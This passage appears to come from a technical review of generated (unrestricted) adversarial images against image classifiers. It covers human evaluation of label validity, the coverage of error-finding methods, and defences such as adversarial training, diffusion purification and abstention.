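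Ranking the attacks by Fréchet distance gives exactly the reverse of their order by human rating. Natural Color Fool has the best distance and the worst human rating, while AdvPP has the worst distance and the best human rating. Sample size may explain part of this, since the distance tends to be higher for smaller sets and AdvPP's set is the smallest. Either way, the distance is a poor substitute for human ratings here. Fazlija and colleagues also tested 15 measures that compare each altered image with its original. Even the best one rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with human ratings, and for three attacks its correlation was close to zero.

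GPT-4o gave 95.8% of the real photographs a positive rating but missed most of AdvPP's changes. Rating all 2,966 images would cost about $4.90, compared with about £215 for a study with people. Newer models may do better, but they could also share weaknesses with the attacked classifier.

None of these ratings measures whether an image's label is still correct, because the participants judged whether someone had modified the image and didn't name its class. This matters most for ACA, whose outputs Fazlija and colleagues describe as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals. Their definition of an unrestricted adversarial example requires most people to give the original and the altered image the same label, but they didn't test that condition.

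An earlier survey, in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability* (2023), tested how noticeable the changes were but likewise did not test whether the images still showed the intended class. Its 87 participants, most of them unfamiliar with adversarial attacks, compared real images with results from PGD and Diff-PGD and found Diff-PGD's changes less noticeable than PGD's.

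According to Fazlija and colleagues' review of the literature, the papers that introduced DiffAttack, AdvDiffuser and ACA used only automatic measures of image quality, as did Na and colleagues' paper on Latent-HSJA. The review lists Dai and colleagues' paper and the one on AdvPP among those that used human raters. Collins and colleagues include a user study in an appendix. But Dai and colleagues and Collins and colleagues compare attacks using success rates that count only the classifier's errors, so an image that no longer shows what it was meant to show can still count as a success.

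A recent survey, *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), doesn't treat human judgement as a standard requirement either. It catalogues fifty papers, including eighteen attacks on image classifiers, and compares attacks by success rate, transfer, number of queries, ability to evade defences and perplexity (a measure of how predictable a text is). None of the eight questions in its checklist for judging a paper's quality concerns human evaluation.

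Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. With 400 randomly chosen images, a researcher can estimate label validity to within about 5 percentage points, at 95% confidence. Five viewers per image would give 2,000 answers. Fazlija and colleagues paid people £9 an hour to rate 100 images each, which took about 18 minutes. At that rate, 2,000 answers would cost about £54, plus fees and payments to people who fail the initial tests. Naming a class may take longer than rating a modification, but even several times this amount would be modest for a research project.

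### The rules of the 2018 contest

The rules of Brown and colleagues' proposed contest deal with most of these problems. They chose two classes that people don't confuse, birds and bicycles, and removed every photograph on which their human judges disagreed. A competing classifier can answer "bird" or "bicycle" or abstain. To prevent it from always abstaining, the rules require it to answer on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images and to get all of those answers right. It may abstain on any adversarial image without penalty.

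At least three judges look at each image an attacker submits. They say whether it contains a bird, or any depiction of one, and then answer the same question about a bicycle. They can answer "definitely yes" or "definitely no", or choose one of two answers that mean they are unsure. To give a definite answer, a judge must also be confident that no other judge would guess the opposite.

An image is valid only if every judge answers "definitely yes" for one class, bird or bicycle, and "definitely no" for the other. The object must also fill at least half of the picture, with no part hidden or cut off, and must look like a real bird or bicycle rather than a toy or a drawing. Photorealistic renderings are allowed, so generated images can qualify.

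Under these rules, the generator's failures no longer inflate the count, because the rules don't depend on the requested class. If an attacker requests a bicycle and the generator draws a bird, the judges call it a bird. The attacker then wins only if the classifier labels it a bicycle with high confidence. The rules also exclude any picture that contains both classes.

This strictness also excludes some real mistakes. Most people would recognise a bicycle half hidden behind a car, and a classifier that confidently called it a bird would be wrong, but the contest wouldn't count the error. The rules work well for proving that a classifier makes at least one clear mistake, but they would undercount the mistakes a method finds.

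An attacker can also exploit the judges' errors by submitting many images. Suppose each of the three judges wrongly gives the required definite answers for 30% of doubtful images, independently of the others. All three would then accept 2.7% of these images. The rules allow each team ten submissions a day, so a team that submitted 70 doubtful images in a week would have about two wrongly accepted. Brown and colleagues therefore let defenders appeal to a review board, which can ask more judges or decide the case itself. They also planned to publish every image with each judge's answers.

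The contest's warm-up stage used fixed attacks that perturb, rotate or shift labelled photographs. Brown and colleagues' project page lists a December 2019 entry that classified all the warm-up images correctly when allowed to abstain on 20% of them. The page still describes the full contest as in preparation and gives no results for images made from scratch.

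## How much of the set of adversarial images do these methods reach?

A method can produce thousands of images that people label correctly and the classifier gets wrong, but they may all show the same mistake. This may not matter to an attacker who needs only one image, but a tester who wants to know which mistakes a classifier makes needs examples of the different kinds, in roughly the proportions in which they occur.

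### What full coverage would mean

Take a generator $g$ and a source class $y$, and let $p(z)$ be the prior density of the latent vector $z$. As before, $o$ gives the label that people see and $f$ the classifier's label. The latent vectors to cover are

$$E = \{z \mid o(g(z, y)) = y \ne f(g(z, y))\}.$$

In this section, an "error" is an image made from a vector in $E$, so the generator's own failures don't count. If a random draw falls in $E$ with probability $\mu$, the reference distribution has density $p(z)/\mu$ inside $E$ and 0 outside it. Sampling from it returns each kind of error in proportion to how often the generator produces it without an attack.

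Random drawing achieves this without any search. The tester generates images, discards those that the classifier labels correctly and asks people about the rest. If 1% of draws are errors, finding one takes 100 draws on average, and the errors found are an unbiased sample of that generator's errors. A rate of 1% is realistic, since Buzhinsky and colleagues' classifiers mislabelled 1.0% to 5.1% of generated images without an attack. Rare kinds of error take much longer to find. To have a 95% chance of seeing a kind that makes up 1% of the errors, a tester needs about 300 errors, or 30,000 draws at that 1% rate.

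With a GAN, drawing images at random can take less compute than a latent search. A backward pass through a network usually takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so each of Song and colleagues' searches, at 100 to 500 steps, took about as much as 300 to 1,500 random draws. The search only becomes worthwhile when errors are rarer, or when the attacker wants one particular wrong label. Diffusion models are slower, which favours guidance over random drawing. AdvDiff took 9.2 seconds to make one guided image in five rounds of generation, or about 1.8 seconds per round. At that speed, 100 random draws would take about three minutes, some 20 times as long.

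Researchers who test autonomous systems also aim to sample from the distribution of failures. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) trains a diffusion model to represent this distribution, but notes that collecting enough training data is hard when failures are rare.

### A search that stops at the first error

Suppose the latent vector is a single number with a standard Gaussian prior, and errors occur when it is between 1.00 and 1.02 or above 2.5. The near region contains 0.48% of all draws and the far region 0.62%, so the far region holds about 56% of the errors.

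Now suppose a search always moves upwards in very small steps and stops at the first error. The 84% of starts that lie below 1 all end in the near region. Only the 15% of starts above 1.02 can reach the far region, and most of those stop at its edge. Half of the errors in the far region lie above 2.74, and the search produces an image there only if it starts there, which happens about 0.3% of the time. A penalty on distance from the starting noise, like Song and colleagues', would bias the search further towards nearby errors.

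The mix of errors can also depend on the step size, which researchers choose for other reasons. With steps of 0.05, the search would jump over the near region about 60% of the time, and about 66% of its results would be in the far region instead of 15%.

A tester could correct the original mix by weighting each far result by about 3.7 and each near result by about 0.5. But these weights depend on how common each region is under the prior, which a tester would normally have to measure by random sampling. Weighting also can't make up for a region that the search never enters.

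### Trained generators can collapse

An adversarial generator needs only one pass per image after training, but it may learn to produce just a few errors. *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) calls this mode collapse, where the generator makes only some of the kinds of image in its training data or, in the worst case, a single image. *A Novel Framework for Selection of GANs for an Application* (2020) attributes it to a discriminator that judges each image separately, so it doesn't reward variety. When the discriminator learns to reject one kind of image, the generator can switch to another and end up cycling through a small group.

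The attack loss gives no reward for variety either. AT-GAN's attack term averages the classifier's loss over all noise vectors, and a generator that turned every vector into the same successful image could minimise that term perfectly. *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* (2018) anticipated this problem for generators of universal perturbations, which are patterns that fool a classifier when added to almost any picture. To keep the generator from learning one strong pattern, the paper adds the loss

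$$L_{\text{div}} = -\sum_{i \ne j} d\big(h(x + v_i),\, h(x + v_j)\big),$$

where $v_i$ and $v_j$ are patterns from the same training batch, $h$ extracts features from the attacked network and $d$ is a distance. The loss falls as the patterns' effects on the same picture $x$ become more different.

Collapse also occurs in other kinds of training that reward each output on its own. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, describe image generators that produce increasingly similar faces and camera angles when tuned by reinforcement learning. In *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models* (2021), a text generator learned one pattern that fooled its discriminator in most conversations. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports that in one run of training attacks on language models, the average distance between attacks had fallen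 to 0.64 of its original value after 24 updates.

AT-GAN's pixel penalty discourages total collapse because it keeps each output near a different original image, but it also pushes outputs towards the nearest error. In the one-dimensional example, a generator that moved every draw to the nearest error would send all draws below 1.76, or 96% of them, to the near region. Dunn and colleagues' generator has no such penalty and relies on its discriminator to maintain variety.

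### Guidance favours confident mistakes

Ideal guidance multiplies an image's probability by a power of the classifier's confidence in the wrong class. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) analyses this kind of reweighting for tests of safety-critical systems. If $S(x)$ is a score for how much $x$ resembles a failure, the new distribution is

$$p_\beta(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta S(x)}.$$

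The paper proves that this makes failures more common if and only if they score higher than non-failures. When $S$ is the log-confidence in the target class, the extra factor is that confidence raised to the power $\beta$.

Suppose the classifier's confidence in the wrong class is 0.6 throughout the near region and 0.9 throughout the far one. At $\beta = 1$, the far region's share of the errors rises from 56% to 66%. At $\beta = 10$, the weight of each far error relative to each near one grows by a factor of $(0.9/0.6)^{10} \approx 58$, and the far region's share rises to 99%. The next table compares this method with the others, counting only errors.

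| Method | Near region | Far region |
|---|---|---|
| Random drawing | 44% | 56% |
| Upward search with very small steps | 85% | 15% |
| Trained generator that finds the nearest error | 96% | 4% |
| Ideal guidance, $\beta = 1$ | 34% | 66% |
| Ideal guidance, $\beta = 10$ | 1% | 99% |

Guidance has an advantage here because its bias follows a known formula. A tester can recover the original proportions by dividing each image's weight by the confidence raised to the power $\beta$. But at $\beta = 10$, about 13 images in 1,000 would represent 44% of the errors, so the estimate would be very noisy. The correction would also be approximate, because real guidance only approximates the formula.

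### Images outside the generator's range

These methods can find only adversarial images that the generator can produce. *DiverGAN* (2021) notes that latent vectors do not map to every real image, and that a weak generator may map many different vectors to the same few kinds of image. Diffusion models add noise at almost every step, so almost any image has a tiny chance of appearing. Their range in practice is the set of images they produce often enough to matter.

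*Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) compares several ImageNet generators with real photographs. Coverage, like recall, counts the real images with a generated image nearby. But it defines "nearby" by the spacing of the real images, so a generated image doesn't get a larger neighbourhood for being isolated. The Vendi score estimates the effective number of distinct images in a set.

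| Images | Recall | Coverage | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | – | 2,534 |
| ADM, a diffusion model | 0.79 | 0.89 | 2,280 |
| LDM, a diffusion model | 0.76 | 0.93 | 2,155 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 0.74 | 0.96 | 2,210 |
| BigGAN | 0.44 | 0.57 | 1,655 |

Every generator's images are less varied than the real photographs, and BigGAN's are by far the least varied. Attacks that use LDM, such as Lee and colleagues', therefore start with a wider choice of images than attacks that search BigGAN's latent space. Even the higher scores may be too high. *CADMA* (2026) argues that such measures can overestimate coverage because they show whether generated images lie near the real ones, but not whether there are enough of them in each area.

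The classifier may also have a higher error rate on the missing images, since unusual photographs are often hard for both generators and classifiers. Suppose a generator cannot produce 20% of real photographs, and the classifier mislabels 4% of those but only 1% of the rest. Then half of the classifier's errors on real photographs are on images the generator cannot produce, and even an unbiased sample of the errors on generated images would include none of them.

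Some methods find more of the images that a generator can already make, and others extend that range. Restarting a latent search from new noise stays within the range. So do prompts with two classes, as in NatADiff, which lead to pictures that a one-class prompt would rarely give but that Stable Diffusion could already make. Training an adversarial generator changes its parameters, so it can make images that the original could not. Dunn and colleagues' changes to BigGAN's inner layers and the extended latent space in Latent-HSJA also allow images that no ordinary latent vector produces. Strong guidance can also push an image outside the range, but often causes visible flaws.

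Attacks that edit photographs are limited by their starting pictures. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) makes this point about test generators that change pixels. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single starting picture with a distribution over a concept, such as a particular object seen in many settings. They report more varied adversarial images, with different poses, viewpoints and backgrounds.

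### Do the images resemble natural errors?

ImageNet-A is a collection of real photographs that ResNet-50 misclassifies without any attack. For example, it classifies a photograph of a school bus beside snowbanks as a snowplow. Collins and colleagues use the collection to test whether NatADiff's images resemble natural errors. The table gives the FID between each attack's images and ImageNet-A, where a lower number means a closer match. Each column heading names the classifier that supplied the gradient.

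| Images | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance, random target | 92.4 | 89.2 | 95.2 |
| Ordinary guidance, similar target | 92.7 | 93.3 | 98.8 |
| NatADiff, random target | 77.3 | 78.2 | 93.5 |
| NatADiff, similar target | 95.9 | 98.9 | 96.2 |
| DiffAttack | 76.8 | 78.2 | 80.0 |
| ACA | 77.9 | 78.8 | 80.9 |

The unaltered photographs that DiffAttack and ACA start from score 94.7. Collins and colleagues conclude that NatADiff's images resemble natural errors more closely than images from ordinary guidance do. With random targets, this is true for two of the three classifiers and only barely true for the third. With similar targets, NatADiff's images are further from ImageNet-A than those from ordinary guidance for ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, and slightly closer for ViT-H. ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 are also the two classifiers for which similar targets improve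 transfer.

DiffAttack lowers the FID from 94.7 to 76.8 while keeping each photograph's scene much the same, so a large drop doesn't require new kinds of natural error. Collins and colleagues attribute the editing attacks' good scores to the photographs they start from, but those photographs score much worse than the edited versions. Image quality may explain more, since with ResNet-50's gradient, the attacks closest to ImageNet-A also have the lowest Inception Scores. The recognition network behind FID may assign similar features to pictures that confuse it, whether the cause is a misleading background or a visible flaw.

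NatADiff's prompt with two classes contributes little to its score. The FID to ImageNet-A for random targets was 77.3 with the prompt, 78.9 without it, and 81.7 without the image transformations. NatADiff also applied the classifier's gradient earlier, from noise level 700 downwards, whereas ordinary guidance applied it only from level 200, when most of the picture is already settled. This may also help explain why ordinary guidance barely changed the image in the comparison.

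Collins and colleagues also plotted the attacked ResNet-50's features for 12 pairs of classes. NatADiff's images formed one or more separate clusters between the real images of the two classes, which fits the method's aim of mixing them. When 22 people viewed samples from easily recognised classes, they saw the true class in 91% of cases. But the plots also suggest that the images occupy a limited part of the feature space. Natural errors often depend on a target class's usual surroundings, such as the snowbanks, while the prompt names the target class itself.

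Even a perfect FID to ImageNet-A wouldn't establish full coverage, because a set of images can match the summary statistics behind the score and still miss some kinds of error. ImageNet-A is also not a random sample of natural errors, since its makers selected photographs that fool ResNet-50 and used only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A more direct test would measure the share of ImageNet-A photographs with a generated adversarial image nearby, and compare it with the share for errors found by sampling at random from the same generator.

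### Measuring the variety of an attack's images

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey of software-testing methods, lists the average distance between inputs as one measure of diversity. Another measure divides a feature space into cells and counts how many contain an input. Average distance would detect the bias in the one-dimensional example, where 49% of pairs from random drawing contain one error from each region, compared with 26% from the upward search. But it has no ideal value, because an even split between the regions would give a higher average than the true mix, and damaged images can be far apart without showing different mistakes.

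Cell counts and recall, by contrast, mostly ignore proportions. After enough runs, the upward search would fill cells in both regions and appear to cover all the errors, while still undersampling the far region. Dai and colleagues measured AdvDiff's recall against ordinary photographs, so their figure of 0.75 doesn't show what share of ResNet-50's errors the attack can reach.

Stronger changes often make the images more varied but less similar to the originals. In *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025), a measure of how many classes the images covered rose from 18.2 to 41.3 with larger latent changes on ImageNet, while structural similarity to the originals fell from 0.89 to 0.58. Some of the added variety may come from images that no longer show the source class.

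A search can also improve on a poor form of random sampling. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) tested StyleGAN-type generators on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Its search mixed latent vectors to find the point where the classifier's answer changed. This found more errors than random truncation, with better diversity and validity. Truncation pulls latent vectors towards an average, which reduces variety, so this isn't a comparison with plain random sampling.

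The evidence on whether guidance reduces variety is mixed. When Collins and colleagues raised NatADiff's guidance strength from 20 to 200 against ResNet-50, the FID to ordinary photographs rose from 233.5 to 319.0, while the Inception Score hardly changed. They took this as a sign of reduced diversity. However, each setting had only 50 images, far too few for a reliable FID, and FID can also rise because images look worse. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) compared three methods of ordinary guidance towards the correct class on CIFAR-10, and the most accurate method also had the highest recall, a measure of variety. More accurate guidance therefore doesn't always reduce variety, although the comparison didn't include unguided images and the guidance wasn't meant to cause misclassification.

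### Why success rates say little about breadth

An attack's success rate measures how often it works, not how much of the set of adversarial images it reaches. Every row in the one-dimensional table has a success rate of 100%, yet the far region's share ranges from 4% to 99%. A generator that produced the same misclassified image every time would also have a success rate of 100%. Transfer rates don't measure how much of the set is reached either, because a single image can fool ten classifiers.

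Papers claim that their methods reach a wide range of adversarial images, but give little direct evidence. *ScoreAdv* advertises an "unlimited number" of adversarial examples, but any generator that starts from continuous random noise can produce an unlimited number of slightly different images, even after it has collapsed onto one kind of mistake. It also points out that diffusion models cover more of the real distribution than GANs do. That describes the model before the attack, and guidance can then concentrate its output on a small part of that distribution. *Latent Adversarial Defence with Boundary-guided Generation* (2019) uses sample pictures to argue that its digits are more diverse than those from two perturbation attacks, and then reports success rates, which don't measure diversity.

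In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the success rate of ordinary guidance stayed at 100% as its strength rose from 1 to 10, but the Inception Score fell from 32.2 to 20.6. This score is higher when images are recognisable and span a variety of classes. The fall could therefore come from lower quality, less variety or both, and the success rate doesn't measure either of them.

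## What protects a classifier against generated adversarial images?

Defences against generated adversarial images correct some of a classifier's errors but leave many. A developer can train the classifier on generated images that it misclassified, clean each input before classifying it, or reject inputs that look suspicious. The most common defence, training on images with small pixel changes, was designed for a different attack and helps little against generated images.

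### What training on small perturbations covers

Ordinary adversarial training looks for the classifier parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i),$$

where $x_i$ is a training image, $y_i$ its label and $L$ the loss. PGD finds a harmful change $\delta$ to each image, and training then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed images. Every image in this sum lies within $\epsilon$ of a training image. The classifier may also answer correctly further away, but the training doesn't require it to.

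The direction of a change to an image matters as well as its size. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) treats realistic images as a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all images. If a well-trained classifier has almost the same loss on every realistic image $x'$ near $x$, then $\nabla L \cdot (x' - x) \approx 0$ for each of them, so the gradient is at right angles to the surface. An attack that follows the gradient therefore leaves the surface, and training against it mostly makes the classifier less sensitive to patterns that realistic images don't contain.

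They checked this on synthetic letters from 1,000 fonts, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by known amounts. For almost every pixel attack, the nearest valid letter was the original test image. A latent search looks for places where the classifier mislabels realistic images, and the argument fails there because the loss changes along the surface.

Buzhinsky and colleagues trained some classifiers with random noise and tested them on bedroom and church photographs. The smallest pixel change that caused an error was, on average, about five times larger for these classifiers than for the others, but the smallest change in the generative model's latent space that caused an error was no larger. Those latent changes did alter the picture more, so a viewer might notice them more easily.

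### Training on generated errors

A developer can instead use the attack to produce training data:

1. Draw a latent vector for a chosen source class, or find one that reproduces a training image.
2. Draw or search for nearby vectors whose images the classifier mislabels.
3. Label those images with the source class, ideally after people have confirmed that they show it.
4. Retrain the classifier on them together with ordinary images, then repeat the search, because the new classifier makes different mistakes.

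Stutz and colleagues ran the search during training. They trained a separate generator for each class, and the search could change each latent number by up to 0.3. They tested the method on their synthetic letters, on EMNIST (a larger relative of MNIST) and on Fashion-MNIST, with between 250 and 40,000 training images. On the letters, this training raised ordinary accuracy considerably, especially when training images were scarce. The gain was smaller on EMNIST and largely disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, where the generators were less accurate.

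Searching over shifts, rotations and similar changes to real images restored the gain on both datasets, and worked better than making random changes of the same kind. This suggests that the problem was the generators, not the idea of training on realistic errors. Stutz and colleagues also found that a classifier's test error and its vulnerability to latent attacks both fell as they added training data. They conclude that robustness to such attacks is essentially ordinary accuracy on new images.

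In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) tested the method on photographs. They took 69,480 training and 7,200 test images from ten broad ImageNet classes and trained StyleGAN, the predecessor of StyleGAN2, on the training images. They then replaced each photograph with the closest picture that StyleGAN could produce, so every image in the new dataset has a known latent vector.

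They trained ResNet-50 networks against pixel changes of up to 4/255, against latent changes of up to 0.02 per number, or against both. The combined method adds the two losses:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(g(w_i) + \delta),\, y_i) + \max_{\|\lambda\|_\infty \le \eta} L(f_\theta(g(w_i + \lambda)),\, y_i) \Big],$$

where $w_i$ is the latent vector of image $i$, $\epsilon$ is 4/255 and $\eta$ is 0.02.

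The table gives each network's accuracy. The pixel and latent attacks took 50 steps each. The "other attacks" column averages six attacks that no network had trained on: fog, snow, elastic distortion, Gabor noise, JPEG compression and pixel changes limited by Euclidean distance. The average leaves out a seventh attack that Lin and colleagues list, because its figures for four networks are identical on StyleGAN's pictures and on the original photographs, which looks like a copying error.

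| Training | No attack | Pixel attack | Latent attack | Other attacks | Original photographs, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 67.2% |
| Pixel attack | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% | 36.5% | 71.1% |
| Latent attack, one step | 80.8% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 10.5% | 79.2% |
| Latent attack, five steps | 78.1% | 0.3% | 27.5% | 18.5% | 73.9% |
| Both, five steps each | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% | 42.7% | 74.7% |

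Training on pixel attacks gave little protection against latent attacks, and training on latent attacks gave almost none against pixel attacks. Training on both kept nearly all of the protection against pixel attacks and about three quarters of the protection against latent attacks. It also beat training on pixel attacks alone against each of six other attacks, by between 1 point (Gabor noise) and 12 points (fog). Adding the latent attack to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, raised accuracy against latent attacks from 8.9% to 26.8% and lowered accuracy against pixel attacks from 46.1% to 42.6%.

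Unlike pixel training, latent training raised ordinary accuracy. Accuracy also rose on the original photographs, so the networks didn't just learn the quirks of StyleGAN's pictures.

The protection is modest, however. The network that resisted latent attacks best still mislabelled 72.5% of the attacked images, including the roughly 22% it mislabelled without an attack. The attack also used the same generator and the same limit of 0.02 as the training, but an attacker can choose another generator, and a search that starts from random noise has no such limit.

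The isoperimetric inequality helps explain why a thorough search can still find errors after retraining. Retraining could make errors much rarer without moving them much farther from the search's starting points. If it cuts errors from 1% of latent vectors to 0.1%, the distance within which half of all starting points have an error rises only from 2.33 to 3.09.

### What wrong labels do to the training

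Step 3 of the procedure assumes that the image still shows the source class. If a search for misclassified 3s produces a clear 8, retraining teaches the classifier to label that 8 as a 3.

An image that has changed class but kept its old label also produces a higher loss than many real mistakes. If an image labelled "3" now shows an 8, a classifier that correctly gives "8" a confidence of 99% gives "3" at most 1%, so its loss is at least $-\log 0.01 \approx 4.6$. Its loss is only 0.9 on a genuine 3 for which it gives "3" a confidence of 40%. Since the inner search looks for the highest loss, it tends to find images that have changed class whenever its limits allow them.

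The damage from mislabelled images depends on how many correctly labelled images resemble them. Cross-entropy is lowest when the classifier's confidence in each label matches that label's share among similar images. If the training data has 5,000 ordinary 8s and the search adds 150 similar images labelled "3", cross-entropy is lowest at 97% confidence in "8". If the 150 images instead resemble an unusual kind of 8 with only 100 correct examples, it is lowest at 60% confidence in "3", and the classifier gets all of these 8s wrong. Accuracy on a test set with few unusual 8s would barely fall.

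Stutz and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring that the source class remain the most probable one under the true distribution of images and labels. Nobody knows that distribution for real photographs, so they approximate the condition with one generator per class. The approximation is only as good as the generators, and most of their adversarial images of celebrity faces weren't very realistic. They also argue that a well-known theoretical conflict between robustness and accuracy depends on letting the attacker change an image's true label. Requiring the old label for an image that has changed class makes high accuracy impossible by definition.

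Lin and colleagues relied on keeping latent changes small to preserve the labels, and did not have people check them. Training with the stronger five-step search gave lower ordinary accuracy than training with the one-step search, by 2.7 points on StyleGAN's pictures and 5.3 on the original photographs. The five-step search may have produced more images that no longer matched their labels, or its valid images may have been harder to learn from.

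Having people check every image would be expensive. Up to 20 passes over 69,480 images produce about 1.4 million latent examples. Fazlija and colleagues paid roughly 2.7 pence per answer, so getting one answer for each example would cost about £37,500. The workers would also have to keep pace with the training, since each search depends on the classifier's current parameters. It is more practical to collect errors in occasional batches and have people check each batch before retraining, but this gives the classifier fewer examples.

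### Adversarially trained classifiers against diffusion attacks

In 2026, Chen and colleagues tested four ImageNet classifiers that had undergone adversarial training. The classifiers' average accuracy was 83.2% without an attack. Three of the four use the Inception-v3 design, which was also tested without a defense. The table compares the accuracy of one of these three under attack with that of the undefended version.

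| Attack | Inception-v3, ordinary training | Inception-v3, adversarial training | Four defended classifiers, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 34.5% | 42.6% | 43.9% |
| ACA | 32.8% | 35.4% | 35.4% |
| NatADiff | 30.1% | 33.6% | 34.5% |
| APA-GC | 12.4% | 14.9% | 16.5% |
| Query search with wrong-class guidance | 2.1% | 6.2% | 5.5% |

In this pair, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by only 2.5 to 8.1 points. The first four attacks used gradients from other classifiers, so they were not adapted to the defence. The query search was adapted to it, because it used the defended classifier's own confidences, and it left that classifier with almost no correct answers.

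Of the methods compared, only NatADiff makes its images from noise, while the others alter photographs. The comparison counts classifier errors, but people were not asked whether the images still show the source class. NatADiff's figures lack a baseline of unattacked generated images, as they do in Collins and colleagues' own tests.

*ScoreAdv* reports a similar weakness in two classifiers of the same kind. AdvDiff's images fooled them 56.1% and 44.9% of the time, and ScoreAdv's 57.6% and 48.1%. PGD's fooled them only 30.8% and 19.0% of the time. These low rates suggest that the attacks used another network's gradient, since PGD usually does much better when it can use the target classifier's own gradient. Randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, mislabelled 71.2% of AdvDiff's images and 73.8% of ScoreAdv's, compared with 36.7% of PGD's.

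These defences date from 2020 or earlier, and none involved training on generated adversarial images. The results therefore support the claim that protection against small perturbations carries over poorly to diffusion attacks, but they don't show how a classifier trained like Lin and colleagues' would perform against these attacks.

### Cleaning the input first

Another kind of defence leaves the classifier alone and changes the image before classification. Defense-GAN, a method from 2018, searches a generator's latent space for the picture closest to the input $x$,

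$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2,$$

and classifies $G(z^*)$ instead of $x$. A generator trained on clean photographs can't easily reproduce the fine noise of a pixel attack, so the noise tends to disappear. Stutz and colleagues' experiment with letters is the ideal case, since the nearest valid letter was nearly always the original.

An adversarial image found by latent search is already a generator output. If the attacker and the defender use the same generator $G$ and the image is $G(z^0)$, then $z^0$ gives a distance of 0, and a perfect search by the defender would return the image unchanged. An imperfect search, or a different generator, might return a different image and happen to remove the error, but it might also lose details that the classifier needs for ordinary photographs.

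Diffusion purification uses noise instead of a search. DiffPure, introduced in 2022, adds a moderate amount of Gaussian noise to the input, then runs a diffusion model's denoising steps on the noisy image. The noise obscures the attacker's pattern, and the model fills in what a typical image would contain.

A two-number example shows what survives. Suppose the first number describes something that varies between real images, with a standard deviation of 1, and the second is nearly constant, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Purification adds noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to both numbers and then draws a clean image that fits the result. On average, this multiplies a number with variance $v$ by

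$$\frac{v}{v + \sigma^2}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$, the factor is 0.99 for the first number and 0.0099 for the second. If a pixel attack moved the second number by 0.3, purification shrinks that shift to 0.003 on average. Suppose the classifier errs whenever the first number is above 2.33, and a generator has produced an image whose first number is 2.5. Purification moves that number to 2.48 on average, and the classifier still errs about 85% of the time.

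With stronger noise ($\sigma = 0.5$), the image at 2.5 moves to 2.0 on average and remains an error only 29% of the time. But guidance often pushes images well past the boundary, and an image at 3.5 would remain an error 78% of the time. Raising $\sigma$ further erases more of the picture, and eventually the denoised image may no longer show the same object. Even ideal purification leaves the overall error rate on ordinary images at 1% in this example, because the cleaned images follow the same distribution as before and some of them land above 2.33.

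*ScoreAdv* tested three ways of cleaning images made to fool Inception-v3: DiffPure, enlarging the image with a super-resolution network, and NRP, which uses a network trained to remove perturbations. The table gives the attack success rates after subtracting the reported reductions.

| Attack | No cleaning | Super-resolution | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 94.2% | 68.1% | 44.6% | 43.0% |
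| S2I-FGSM | 93.1% | 79.8% | 67.9% | 61.5% |
| DiffAttack | 88.5% | 55.6% | 46.3% | 54.4% |
| AdvDiff | 91.4% | 73.0% | 62.8% | 71.0% |
| ScoreAdv | 93.4% | 75.8% | 68.1% | 74.7% |

DiffPure stopped more than half of PGD's successful attacks but only about a fifth of AdvDiff's and ScoreAdv's, as we would expect from the example. Pixel attacks can also survive defenses. S2I-FGSM, a pixel attack designed to transfer between classifiers, withstood super-resolution and NRP better than AdvDiff did. DiffPure reduced the success rate of DiffAttack's edited photographs about as much as it reduced S2I-FGSM's.

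The images were cleaned after the attack had finished, so no attack was adapted to the cleaning. An attacker who knows about the purifier can include it in the search, by following gradients through it or by querying the purifier and classifier together. Stutz and colleagues note that many earlier defences had already failed against attacks designed specifically for them. The remaining rates in the table may therefore understate what a determined attacker could achieve. They may also overstate the attack's own effect, because cleaning can itself cause mistakes and the comparison includes no unattacked images. The comparison also reports no human check of the labels.

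### Refusing to answer

A classifier can also abstain, as the rules of the 2018 contest allowed. In the simplest version, it abstains when its top confidence is below a threshold. This catches images from searches that stop just across the decision boundary. However, an attacker who knows the threshold can continue the search until the confidence exceeds it, and guidance tends to produce confident mistakes anyway.

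Disagreement between classifiers is harder for an attacker to avoid. Going by the error rates in Collins and colleagues' tests, a system that abstained whenever ResNet-50 and a typical second classifier disagreed would catch at least 35% of NatADiff's images with similar targets and abstain on at most 11% of real photographs. The system would still accept an image if both classifiers gave it the same wrong label, and an attacker with access to both could use their combined gradient to make such an image.

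A detector for generated images estimates whether a model made the picture, not what the picture shows. If a classifier labels a generated stop sign "speed limit" and a detector flags the image, the flag is a reason to distrust the label, but the correct label still has to come from another source, such as a person or another sensor.

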